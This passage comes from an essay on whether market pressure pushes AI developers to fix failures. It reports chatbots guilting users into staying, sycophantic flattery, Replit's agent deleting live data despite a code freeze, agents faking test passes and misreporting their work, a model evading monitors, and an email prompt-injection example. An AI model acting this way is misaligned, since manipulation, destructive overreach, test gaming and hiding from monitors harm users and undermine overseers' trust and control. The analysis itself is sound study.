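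Liu and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested GPT-5 as an automatic citation checker with access to legal databases. It caught every nonexistent case but only 18.2% of wrong page references, largely because free databases often omit the official page numbers. The researchers want developers to build citation checks into free models, or to have those models decline legal work that is beyond them. Such a checker would spare users most of the harm from fake cases, though the model would still tend to invent them.

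Scientific papers show how common invented references can be when no opponent is looking for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were invented. Journals and preprint sites caught only a fraction of them.

### Temporary and deleted chats

A company can keep a copy of a chat that its model can no longer use. Deleting a chat, or opening a temporary one that the product does not save, may affect memory (what the model can use later), retention (what the company can examine), or both, depending on the company's terms.

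People have good reasons to want both kinds of forgetting. They ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a conversation that nobody has stored cannot leak or be used as evidence in a divorce case. Businesses want confidentiality too. When Microsoft lifted the limits on Copilot, it promised business customers that it would not retain or see the prompts and responses in their web chats, or train models on them. That promise is a selling point, but it prevents Microsoft from looking through those chats for failures.

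The loss of evidence affects victims most directly. Someone seeking a refund or damages has to show what the chatbot wrote, and a screenshot may be the only proof. The screenshot will rarely show the earlier messages that led to the answer or which version of the model produced it. Researchers can count false citations because courts publish their decisions, but they have no comparable record of bad medical advice given in chats that no longer exist.

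Deleting chats makes it less likely that anyone will trace a loss to the developer's product, much as poor records of disputed withdrawals once protected British banks. This reduces the share of losses that comes back to the developer, even when users are right to want their chats deleted.

Retaining chats makes it possible to detect danger, but someone still has to act on it. After a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI said that its systems had flagged the suspect's earlier chats about gun violence. According to the AI Incident Database, the company had reviewed the chats and banned the account but had not told the police because it saw no credible, imminent threat. It contacted them after the attack.

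## Companions and engagement: failures that bring in revenue

Users didn't mind OpenAI's safety summaries, but some fixes remove behaviour that keeps people talking, subscribing or looking at advertisements. For these fixes, ΔR is negative, as it was for the companion in the invented example.

Such behaviour can make money even if users don't enjoy it. Good evidence comes from what happens when they try to leave.

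### What companions reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to chatbots, even though they could just close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. Longer conversations were more likely to include one. When a user says goodbye, the company learns that they are about to leave and has one last chance to keep them.

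To find out how companion apps use that chance, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 1,200 replies to these goodbyes, 200 from each of six popular apps. Two of them then marked which replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving.

Such replies followed 59% of farewells on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The average for these five apps was 37%. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose.

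Flourish shows that a companion can let people leave. It carried no advertisements and sold no premium add-ons, so it is impossible to tell whether it let them leave because of its purpose or because it had no financial motive to keep them. The audit also doesn't prove that the other companies made their companions clingy on purpose. Character.ai advertises millions of characters created by users, and some may be clingy because a user wrote them that way. The company can profit from the longer conversations whether or not it intended the clinginess.

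De Freitas and colleagues then ran three online experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 people read one of the manipulative replies or a neutral one in a conversation on a fictional app, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines these results with the audit's findings.

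| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Neediness: "I exist solely for you" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to answer: "You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
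| Curiosity: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

All five replies kept people chatting longer. The curiosity hook worked best, and the researchers reported that it increased the number of messages by up to 14 times. The absolute increase was smaller than that suggests, because at least three-quarters of the people who got a neutral farewell wrote nothing more. The hook added about 82 seconds per person. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

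Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In 75% of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% the person answered politely, as they might with a human being. One participant reassured the chatbot, "You have been more than enough". A company that measures only minutes and messages would count these people as engaged customers.

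The last experiment also found that some of these tactics could hurt the company. Restraint and neediness raised people's intent to quit by 28 and 24 points, and made them more likely to speak badly of the app and to say that its maker deserved to be sued. Pressure to answer increased the intent to quit and to speak badly of the app, but not the belief that the company deserved to be sued. The curiosity hook had no significant effect on any of these measures. Participants were reacting to one line from an imaginary app, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year might forgive more or feel more betrayed. The lawsuits that companion companies face, such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concern far more serious harm than a clingy reply to a user's goodbye.

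A company that tested all five replies on its own customers would probably drop restraint and neediness and keep the curiosity hook. The apps in the audit still used neediness more often than curiosity. Customer complaints could therefore make companions more polite without making them less manipulative. In an interview with Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, Julian De Freitas says he thinks users may abandon an app once they detect manipulation, but worries that the most effective tactics are the ones users don't notice.

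### How the company gets paid

The value of those extra seconds depends on how the company charges. Suppose a companion has a million users and the curiosity hook keeps each of them talking for an extra 40 minutes a month. That is roughly what the effect in the experiment would add up to if it were repeated daily, although people might tire of the trick.

If the app earns 1 cent of advertising revenue for every ten minutes, the hook brings in $40,000 a month.

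If the app relies on in-app purchases, the revenue from a hook depends on what it leads the user to buy. One hook in the study's examples offers to show the user a selfie. An app with a million users that charged $5 for the picture and sold it to one in 200 of them each month would earn $25,000 a month.

With a flat subscription, the company earns nothing directly from the extra minutes and has to pay for the computing power they use. If that computing power costs 1 cent per user, or $10,000 a month in total, and a subscription costs $10, the hook pays for itself only if it prevents at least 1,000 cancellations a month.

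A flat subscription therefore gives a company less reason to prolong each chat, but it still rewards attachment. FlowingData's *Falling out of love with a chatbot* (2025) quotes a New York Times report about Ayrin, a woman who had fallen in love with a ChatGPT persona. By the end of March she was barely using ChatGPT but was still paying $200 a month. For a company that sells subscriptions, someone who pays and rarely logs in is about as profitable as a customer can be, while a company that relies on advertising would earn almost nothing from her.

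The hook can also harm users far more than it benefits the company. In the advertising example, each user loses eight hours a year. If they value an hour at $1, the total harm is $8 million, against $480,000 of revenue. If removing the hook costs $20,000, the break-even share is ($20,000 + $480,000) ÷ $8 million, or about 0.06. The company is likely to bear less than even this small share, because nobody will demand compensation for losing 82 seconds.

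The audit offers only weak evidence on whether advertising makes companions more manipulative. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates, both carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest of the five. All five sold premium add-ons, so the comparison includes no app that relied only on a flat subscription.

The same question now applies to general-purpose chatbots. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements to ChatGPT's Free and Go plans in February 2026. Until then, an extra hour with a free user consumed computing power and earned OpenAI nothing directly, though it might have persuaded the person to subscribe later. Now that hour can bring in advertising revenue, so a safety fix that makes free users talk less can cost OpenAI more than it did before. Advertisers could push OpenAI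 to make such fixes if they object to their advertisements appearing beside a delusional user's conversation. There is little public evidence so far on whether the advertisements have changed how ChatGPT behaves.

### Sycophantic advice

People resent a needy goodbye, but they tend to like sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than humans did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

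The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in the wrong in one of four disputes and read an answer that either backed them or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a model that either backed them or disagreed with them.

After the live chat, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other participants did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical answers apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

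Yet people rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher in quality. They trusted the model 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". Neither making the answers sound less human nor telling people that an AI had written them weakened the answers' effect on people's judgment.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their ratings point to a negative ΔR but may exaggerate its size. The experiments compared agreement with outright disapproval, because readers tended to take neutral answers as agreement. A developer could lose fewer users by training a model to disagree more tactfully. The experiments also relied on intentions that participants stated after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back.

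Users might eventually learn from experience to distrust flattery, but they would first have to connect the harm with the advice. Someone who follows bad advice and loses a friend has a reason to stop asking the chatbot, but may not recognize it, because the advice has left them more certain that the friend was to blame. The friend never gets an apology and may not be a customer.

### The GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI

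In April 2025 a similar preference affected ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, that the company began releasing on April 24. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made the sycophancy worse in some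 cases.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The small group seemed to like it. The company's automated tests looked good too, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions instead, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

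By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT-4o. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer when it arrives. A user who is warmly encouraged to quit a job may give a thumbs-up that evening and regret quitting six months later, but the rating won't reflect that regret.

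OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases that have behaviour problems, even when A/B tests look good. If it keeps the second promise, it will sometimes hold back a version that its users prefer.

### What employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times in November, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval. It reports that OpenAI had tested several candidates for the April update. The winner, known internally as HH, did well in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The article also reports that users' return rate had become an important measure of success by then. OpenAI's own account mentions usage patterns only as one of several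 things that such tests measure.

The accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The reporters write that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

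The newspaper's account also makes the rollback look less complete. OpenAI said users had gone back to a more balanced model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this model, called GG internally, dated from late March and was one of the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT did not get a less validating default model until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.

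The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI had not noticed the scale of the problem, partly because its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress.

A/B tests are badly suited to finding such cases. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It did not claim that the chatbot had caused these symptoms. At the same rate, a test on 100,000 users would include 70 such people. If a new version made them talk to ChatGPT for hours every day, the test would show slightly higher engagement.

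An earlier study by OpenAI and MIT suggested that high engagement could be a bad sign. It included a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long trial with 981 people, and the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more. Either way, a company cannot treat rising use as evidence that its users are doing well.

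### The protest over GPT-4o's removal

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. GPT-5 was safer. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped with anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". OpenAI gave in within days and restored the model for paying users, as Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* lists the subscriptions that included it, from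 $20 to $200 a month, and says Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

Affection for the model was only part of the reason for the protest. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 #keep4o posts. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it for work. Posts that complained of having no choice were more likely to frame the issue as one of users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so the findings apply to the protesters, not to ChatGPT users in general. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which covers tens of thousands of posts from the longer campaign, found about as many posts about OpenAI's response and trustworthiness as about people's experiences with the model.

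OpenAI therefore lost some of the goodwill because it removed the old model abruptly, not because the new one behaved more safely. It could have kept more goodwill by giving notice and leaving the old model available for a few months, but people in danger from the old model would then have kept using it.

By October, OpenAI was worried about usage. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. According to four employees, Turley wrote that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

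OpenAI could pursue that goal with better search or faster answers, so the memo doesn't prove that the company meant to bring sycophancy back, but it does show that the head of the product linked a safety improvement with weaker demand. In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could relax its restrictions. Users could now choose a personality such as "friendly" or "quirky".

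On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It said that feedback from users who liked the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more warmth and more control over tone. It also said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage may understate the model's commercial importance, because OpenAI had restored the model only for paying users. If OpenAI counted free users and one user in 20 paid, 2% of paying users still chose GPT-4o each day.

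Some users remained deeply attached to GPT-4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported on their attempts to recreate it. OpenAI said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that the model would remain available through the API, so businesses could still build products on it.

The sequence fits the formula because OpenAI reversed the removal when it was losing subscribers, and completed it once most of the people who had objected had accepted newer models. The company may have had other reasons, such as the cost of maintaining old models and the lawsuits over ChatGPT's role in users' deaths.

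### Whether the market punishes flattery

Some people expect companies to keep supplying flattery because it sells. The newsletter jasmi.news argues that the GPT-4o episode was never a technical failure, since OpenAI could make the model flatter users less and eventually did. On this view, safety conflicted with the company's product goals, and what people say they want conflicted with what they reward with a thumbs-up. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* adds that helpfulness is harder to measure than user retention and less directly connected to quarterly earnings. A company could end up optimising for retention without anyone deciding to manipulate people.

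The opposing view is that a company whose product flatters users eventually loses its reputation and its customers. The best evidence is what happened to HH. Its A/B results were excellent, but vocal users mocked it as soon as it was public. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it had replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing HH within days. Participants in the farewell experiments who read needy or coercive replies were also ready to leave.

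In both cases, though, people objected to behaviour they could easily see. GG, which flattered users less blatantly than HH, became the default again. The curiosity hook provoked no significant backlash, and participants in the sycophancy experiments often thought the flattering model was fair. Market pressure seems able to remove flattery that embarrasses a company in screenshots, but there is much less evidence that it removes flattery that users mistake for good advice.

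Long-term data on cancellations could settle more of the dispute. A developer could give one group of users a less sycophantic model for a year and compare their subscriptions, complaints and well-being with those of a control group. An A/B test that lasts a few weeks would miss customers who leave after losing a job or a marriage because of flattering advice. If there are many such customers, ΔR could be negative in the first month and positive by the end of the year. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-4o and GPT-5.

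Business customers might also punish sycophancy. A company that pays for a model to review its contracts wants to hear about the bad clauses, and loses money if the model praises them. A developer that earns most of its revenue from such customers therefore has more to gain from reducing sycophancy. But this revenue can't be the only motive for working on the problem. Anthropic, which now depends heavily on business customers, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, before it had released its Claude models to the public.

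Other business customers want the opposite, because they sell companionship. In 2020 Replika was building its companions on OpenAI's models, and many of its users fell in love with them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some OpenAI employees thought it too risky to let Replika use the technology, while others argued that adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. By 2025, facing much stronger competition, OpenAI was preparing to allow erotic conversations for adults in ChatGPT.

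## Agents: failures the customer notices and failures the customer misses

People use an agent to get a task done, so its mistakes seldom please them the way a companion's flattery can. If a coding agent breaks a shop's checkout page, the shop loses orders the same day and can replace the agent with a competitor's within days. Because the customer pays for the product, notices the failure and can switch, agents put developers under the strongest commercial pressure of the four deployment formats to fix failures.

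An agent's disobedience costs the seller money only if the customer detects it and soon suffers from it. Suppose an agent that handles insurance claims learns which false details get past the insurer's fraud checks. Its user sees only that claims now go through quickly, and may recommend the agent to friends. Such cases weaken the argument some people make that commercial pressure will keep future agents obedient. They argue that disobedient agents won't sell, so developers will either solve the problem or fail so visibly that everyone will know it remains unsolved.

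The invented figures below compare two failures of a coding agent over a million tasks. In one, the agent deletes a customer's database. In the other, it makes a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

| | Deleted database | Faked test result |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 50 tasks |
| Loss per failure | $20,000 | $100 |
| Total harm | $2 million | $2 million |
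| Customers who notice | 100% | 20% |
| Of those, customers who blame the agent | 90% | 50% |
| Share of the loss they recover | 50% | 50% |
| Returned share (s) | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Cost to the seller | $900,000 | $100,000 |

The two failures do equal harm, but if halving either one costs $300,000, the seller gains a net $150,000 by halving deletions and loses a net $250,000 by halving faked tests. A customer may not find the bug hidden by a faked test until months later, after other people and agents have changed the code, and may then not know what caused it. Until then, the agent appears to finish more tasks, which could help sales.

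Public complaints about agents are lopsided in the same way. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, mostly programmers' complaints on sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions and only 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and people have more reason to complain about a lost database than about a tampered test. The counts reflect what users notice and choose to report, so a developer that set its priorities by complaints would probably work on destructive actions first.

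### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent 12 days building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing. But on July 18 it deleted live records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

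The agent then told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion, but he recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration with real data, and that he lost around 100 hours of work to the episode. It also explains that the agent could reach live data because Replit used a single database for previewing, testing and running an app.

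Lemkin posted screenshots on X and, according to The Stack, asked "how could anyone on planet earth use it in production". By July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company was already separating development databases from live ones. NDTV reports that Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, said users could restore backups with one click, and said Replit was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risking their code. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that the company soon separated the databases for all new apps.

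Replit had strong commercial reasons to act quickly. Lemkin saw the loss at once, knew which product had caused it, and described it to an audience that probably included many potential customers. Refunding one user cost the company almost nothing, but his question threatened future sales to every business with live data. The main fix was standard engineering practice, so the company did not have to invent anything.

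Separating the development database from the live one limits what a disobedient agent can destroy, but it doesn't make the agent more obedient. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database, but when a user publishes an app, changes to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. If the agent has deleted a column during development and the user publishes without noticing, the live database loses that column too.

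Replit's repair did not protect other companies' customers. In 2026, a Cursor agent, made by a different firm, wiped a company's database. A visible failure can push one seller to fix its product within a weekend, while its competitors don't act until their own products fail.

### Tests that pass when the code is wrong

Programmers use tests, small programs that check whether other code gives the right results. An agent told to make a failing test pass can repair the code, but it can also delete the test or write code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers. The customer sees the same "passed" message in each case.

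Researchers call the dishonest versions reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Reinforcement learning may encourage it, because an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues that working out what the grader rewards is a reliable way to score well under almost any grading scheme, so a model may learn to do this habitually. A customer who checks only whether the tests pass acts much like such a grader.

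Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject one. By the time a customer catches one agent cheating, others on its team may already have copied it.

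Customers also rely on the agent's own account of its work, which can be false. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. AISI's use of "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive, but the institute warns that such behaviour could mislead users when success is hard to verify. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 real cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and engaged in some form of deception.

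Developers have nevertheless reported large improvements. In one Anthropic evaluation, a model summarises a coding session in which tests fail and some features don't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so 4.6% of the time, according to a marketing agency's review of Anthropic's report on the newer model (Digital Applied, 2026). The related Claude Mythos 5 scored 6.0%, and was more likely to describe a real bug as a "design decision" than to flag it. A customer without programming skills would struggle to spot that kind of dishonesty.

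Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for misaligned behaviour when outside customers use the model, which it says takes significant computing resources.

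These companies also use their own coding agents, so they bear the whole loss when a faked test gets into their own software. They have another reason to fix cheating, because a study Anthropic published in August 2026 found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways.

The developers' measurements could still miss much of the cheating. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. Astra also sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1's skill at completing hidden side tasks weak evidence that it, too, may be harder to monitor. If cheating becomes harder to detect, a falling count of flags could mean less cheating or better-hidden cheating. Efroni's method avoids part of this problem by planting a loophole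 in each task and automatically recording whether the agent uses it. The usual alternatives, human inspectors and AI judges, can both be unreliable.

### What Gray Swan's scores say about competition

A buyer who cannot detect cheating can still choose a model that cheats less if someone publishes a comparison. On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. The table shows nine of the 20 models.

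| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In an example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), someone asks an agent to free up space in storage that several teams share. The agent deletes a 9,100 MB file that another team is still using, then finishes without reporting this. The person who asked sees the extra space and has no reason to complain.

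The low scores show that developers can build capable agents that rarely cheat on such tasks, so a company whose model cheats in half its runs can't easily call the problem unavoidable. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both sell coding agents to businesses, took the seven best places, as one would expect if demanding customers had pushed the companies to reduce cheating.

But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are sold in the same market, and competition had not forced their developers to reduce cheating to the level of the best models, perhaps because buyers could not see the difference. Before December, buyers had to rely mostly on what developers published about their own models. The tracker may change this, and Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will start a race to the top on safety. Evidence of such a race would be that, after the scores came out, customers left the worst-performing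 models or the developers of those models improved their next ones.

Differences within a single company are also hard to explain by competition alone. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, although they all face the same rivals. Anthropic's score fell from 14.1% with Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Newer training methods may account for much of this, but the scores don't show whether a developer adopted them to please customers, to make training work better or to prevent more dangerous behaviour.

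Small differences near the top of the table mean little. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so its true rate could be almost twice its score or less than a third of it. The scenarios also aren't a random sample of any business's work, so a business that gives Gemini 4 Neon 10,000 tasks might get more or fewer than 800 cheats. The score doesn't measure how much each cheat would cost the business.

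A model can also perform well on tests of one kind of disobedience and badly on tests of another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Astra carried out forbidden cyberattacks more often than previous OpenAI models, even though OpenAI's own tests showed it respecting boundaries better. AISI simulated the scenarios and switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, so the result reflects the model's tendency to attack rather than how the finished product behaves. Agents that harm outside organisations also raise a different problem, because the victim is not the customer.

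Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Buyers who use its scores have to trust that these sales don't affect the scores.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before they act. A coding agent might display a command that deletes a folder and wait for the user to approve it. This gives the user a chance to stop a mistake. It also lets the seller point out that the user approved the deletion if the folder turns out to have been important.

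Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts asking permission to run a command. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read the plans but approve commands without reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

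To test how closely people read approval prompts, Anthropic hired a research vendor to give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

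Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sends each action to a classifier, an automatic check that lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. The classifier caught 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Human testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have raised the total to 943, but someone would have had to read every prompt.

The testers worked on someone else's code and had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those in auto mode may have been doing different work.

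The market should favour auto mode, a safety improvement that also makes the product more pleasant to use. Users at business customers that adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer whose engineers hated the permission prompts. The customer considered letting them skip permissions entirely too dangerous, for security and legal reasons. ΔR is positive in the formula, so Anthropic can profit from the change even if it bears none of the cost of deleted files.

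The figures also suggest that a developer that can block 89% of dangerous commands is more likely to be the least-cost avoider of such mistakes than a user who catches 13.6%. Anthropic writes that frequent prompts place "the review burden on users".

Even when the classifier makes the decision, the customer may still bear the loss. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If auto mode let through a command that deleted a live database, the company could point to that advice and, for API customers, to its contract terms. A court might find this defense less persuasive if it learned how seldom people read approval prompts, and either side might use a log showing that a user had approved 300 commands in an afternoon.

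### Instructions planted by outsiders

Business buyers also worry about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a company's agent sorts emails from suppliers and can access the company's accounts. One email contains a paragraph telling the agent to send copies of all unpaid invoices to an outside address. An employee would probably find this strange, but the agent receives both its employer's instructions and the attacker's email as text, and may follow the attacker's instructions.

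The company can do everything right and still have information stolen through prompt injection, because the attacker chooses what to send and can keep trying. The company may not discover the theft until someone uses the information, and even then it may not trace the theft to one email among thousands. If market pressure depended only on what customers notice afterwards, prompt injection should attract less of it than a deleted database. But a business can also ask about prompt injection before buying, and sellers can measure the risk by attacking their own products. A weakness found before the sale matters commercially even if no customer ever notices an attack.

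When Anthropic announced auto mode, it compared how well its coding agent and OpenAI's Codex resisted attacks. It had commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios against both agents, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of Codex. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% of attacks on Claude succeeded, so most of its advantage came from the models themselves.

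Anthropic paid for this comparison and chose to publish it. The test left out safeguards that both companies build into their browser extensions, and OpenAI had updated Codex's review mode by the time the results appeared. Four weeks later, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to prompt injection than Sol. OpenAI must have started that work before Anthropic's announcement, but both companies evidently expect buyers to care about prompt injection.

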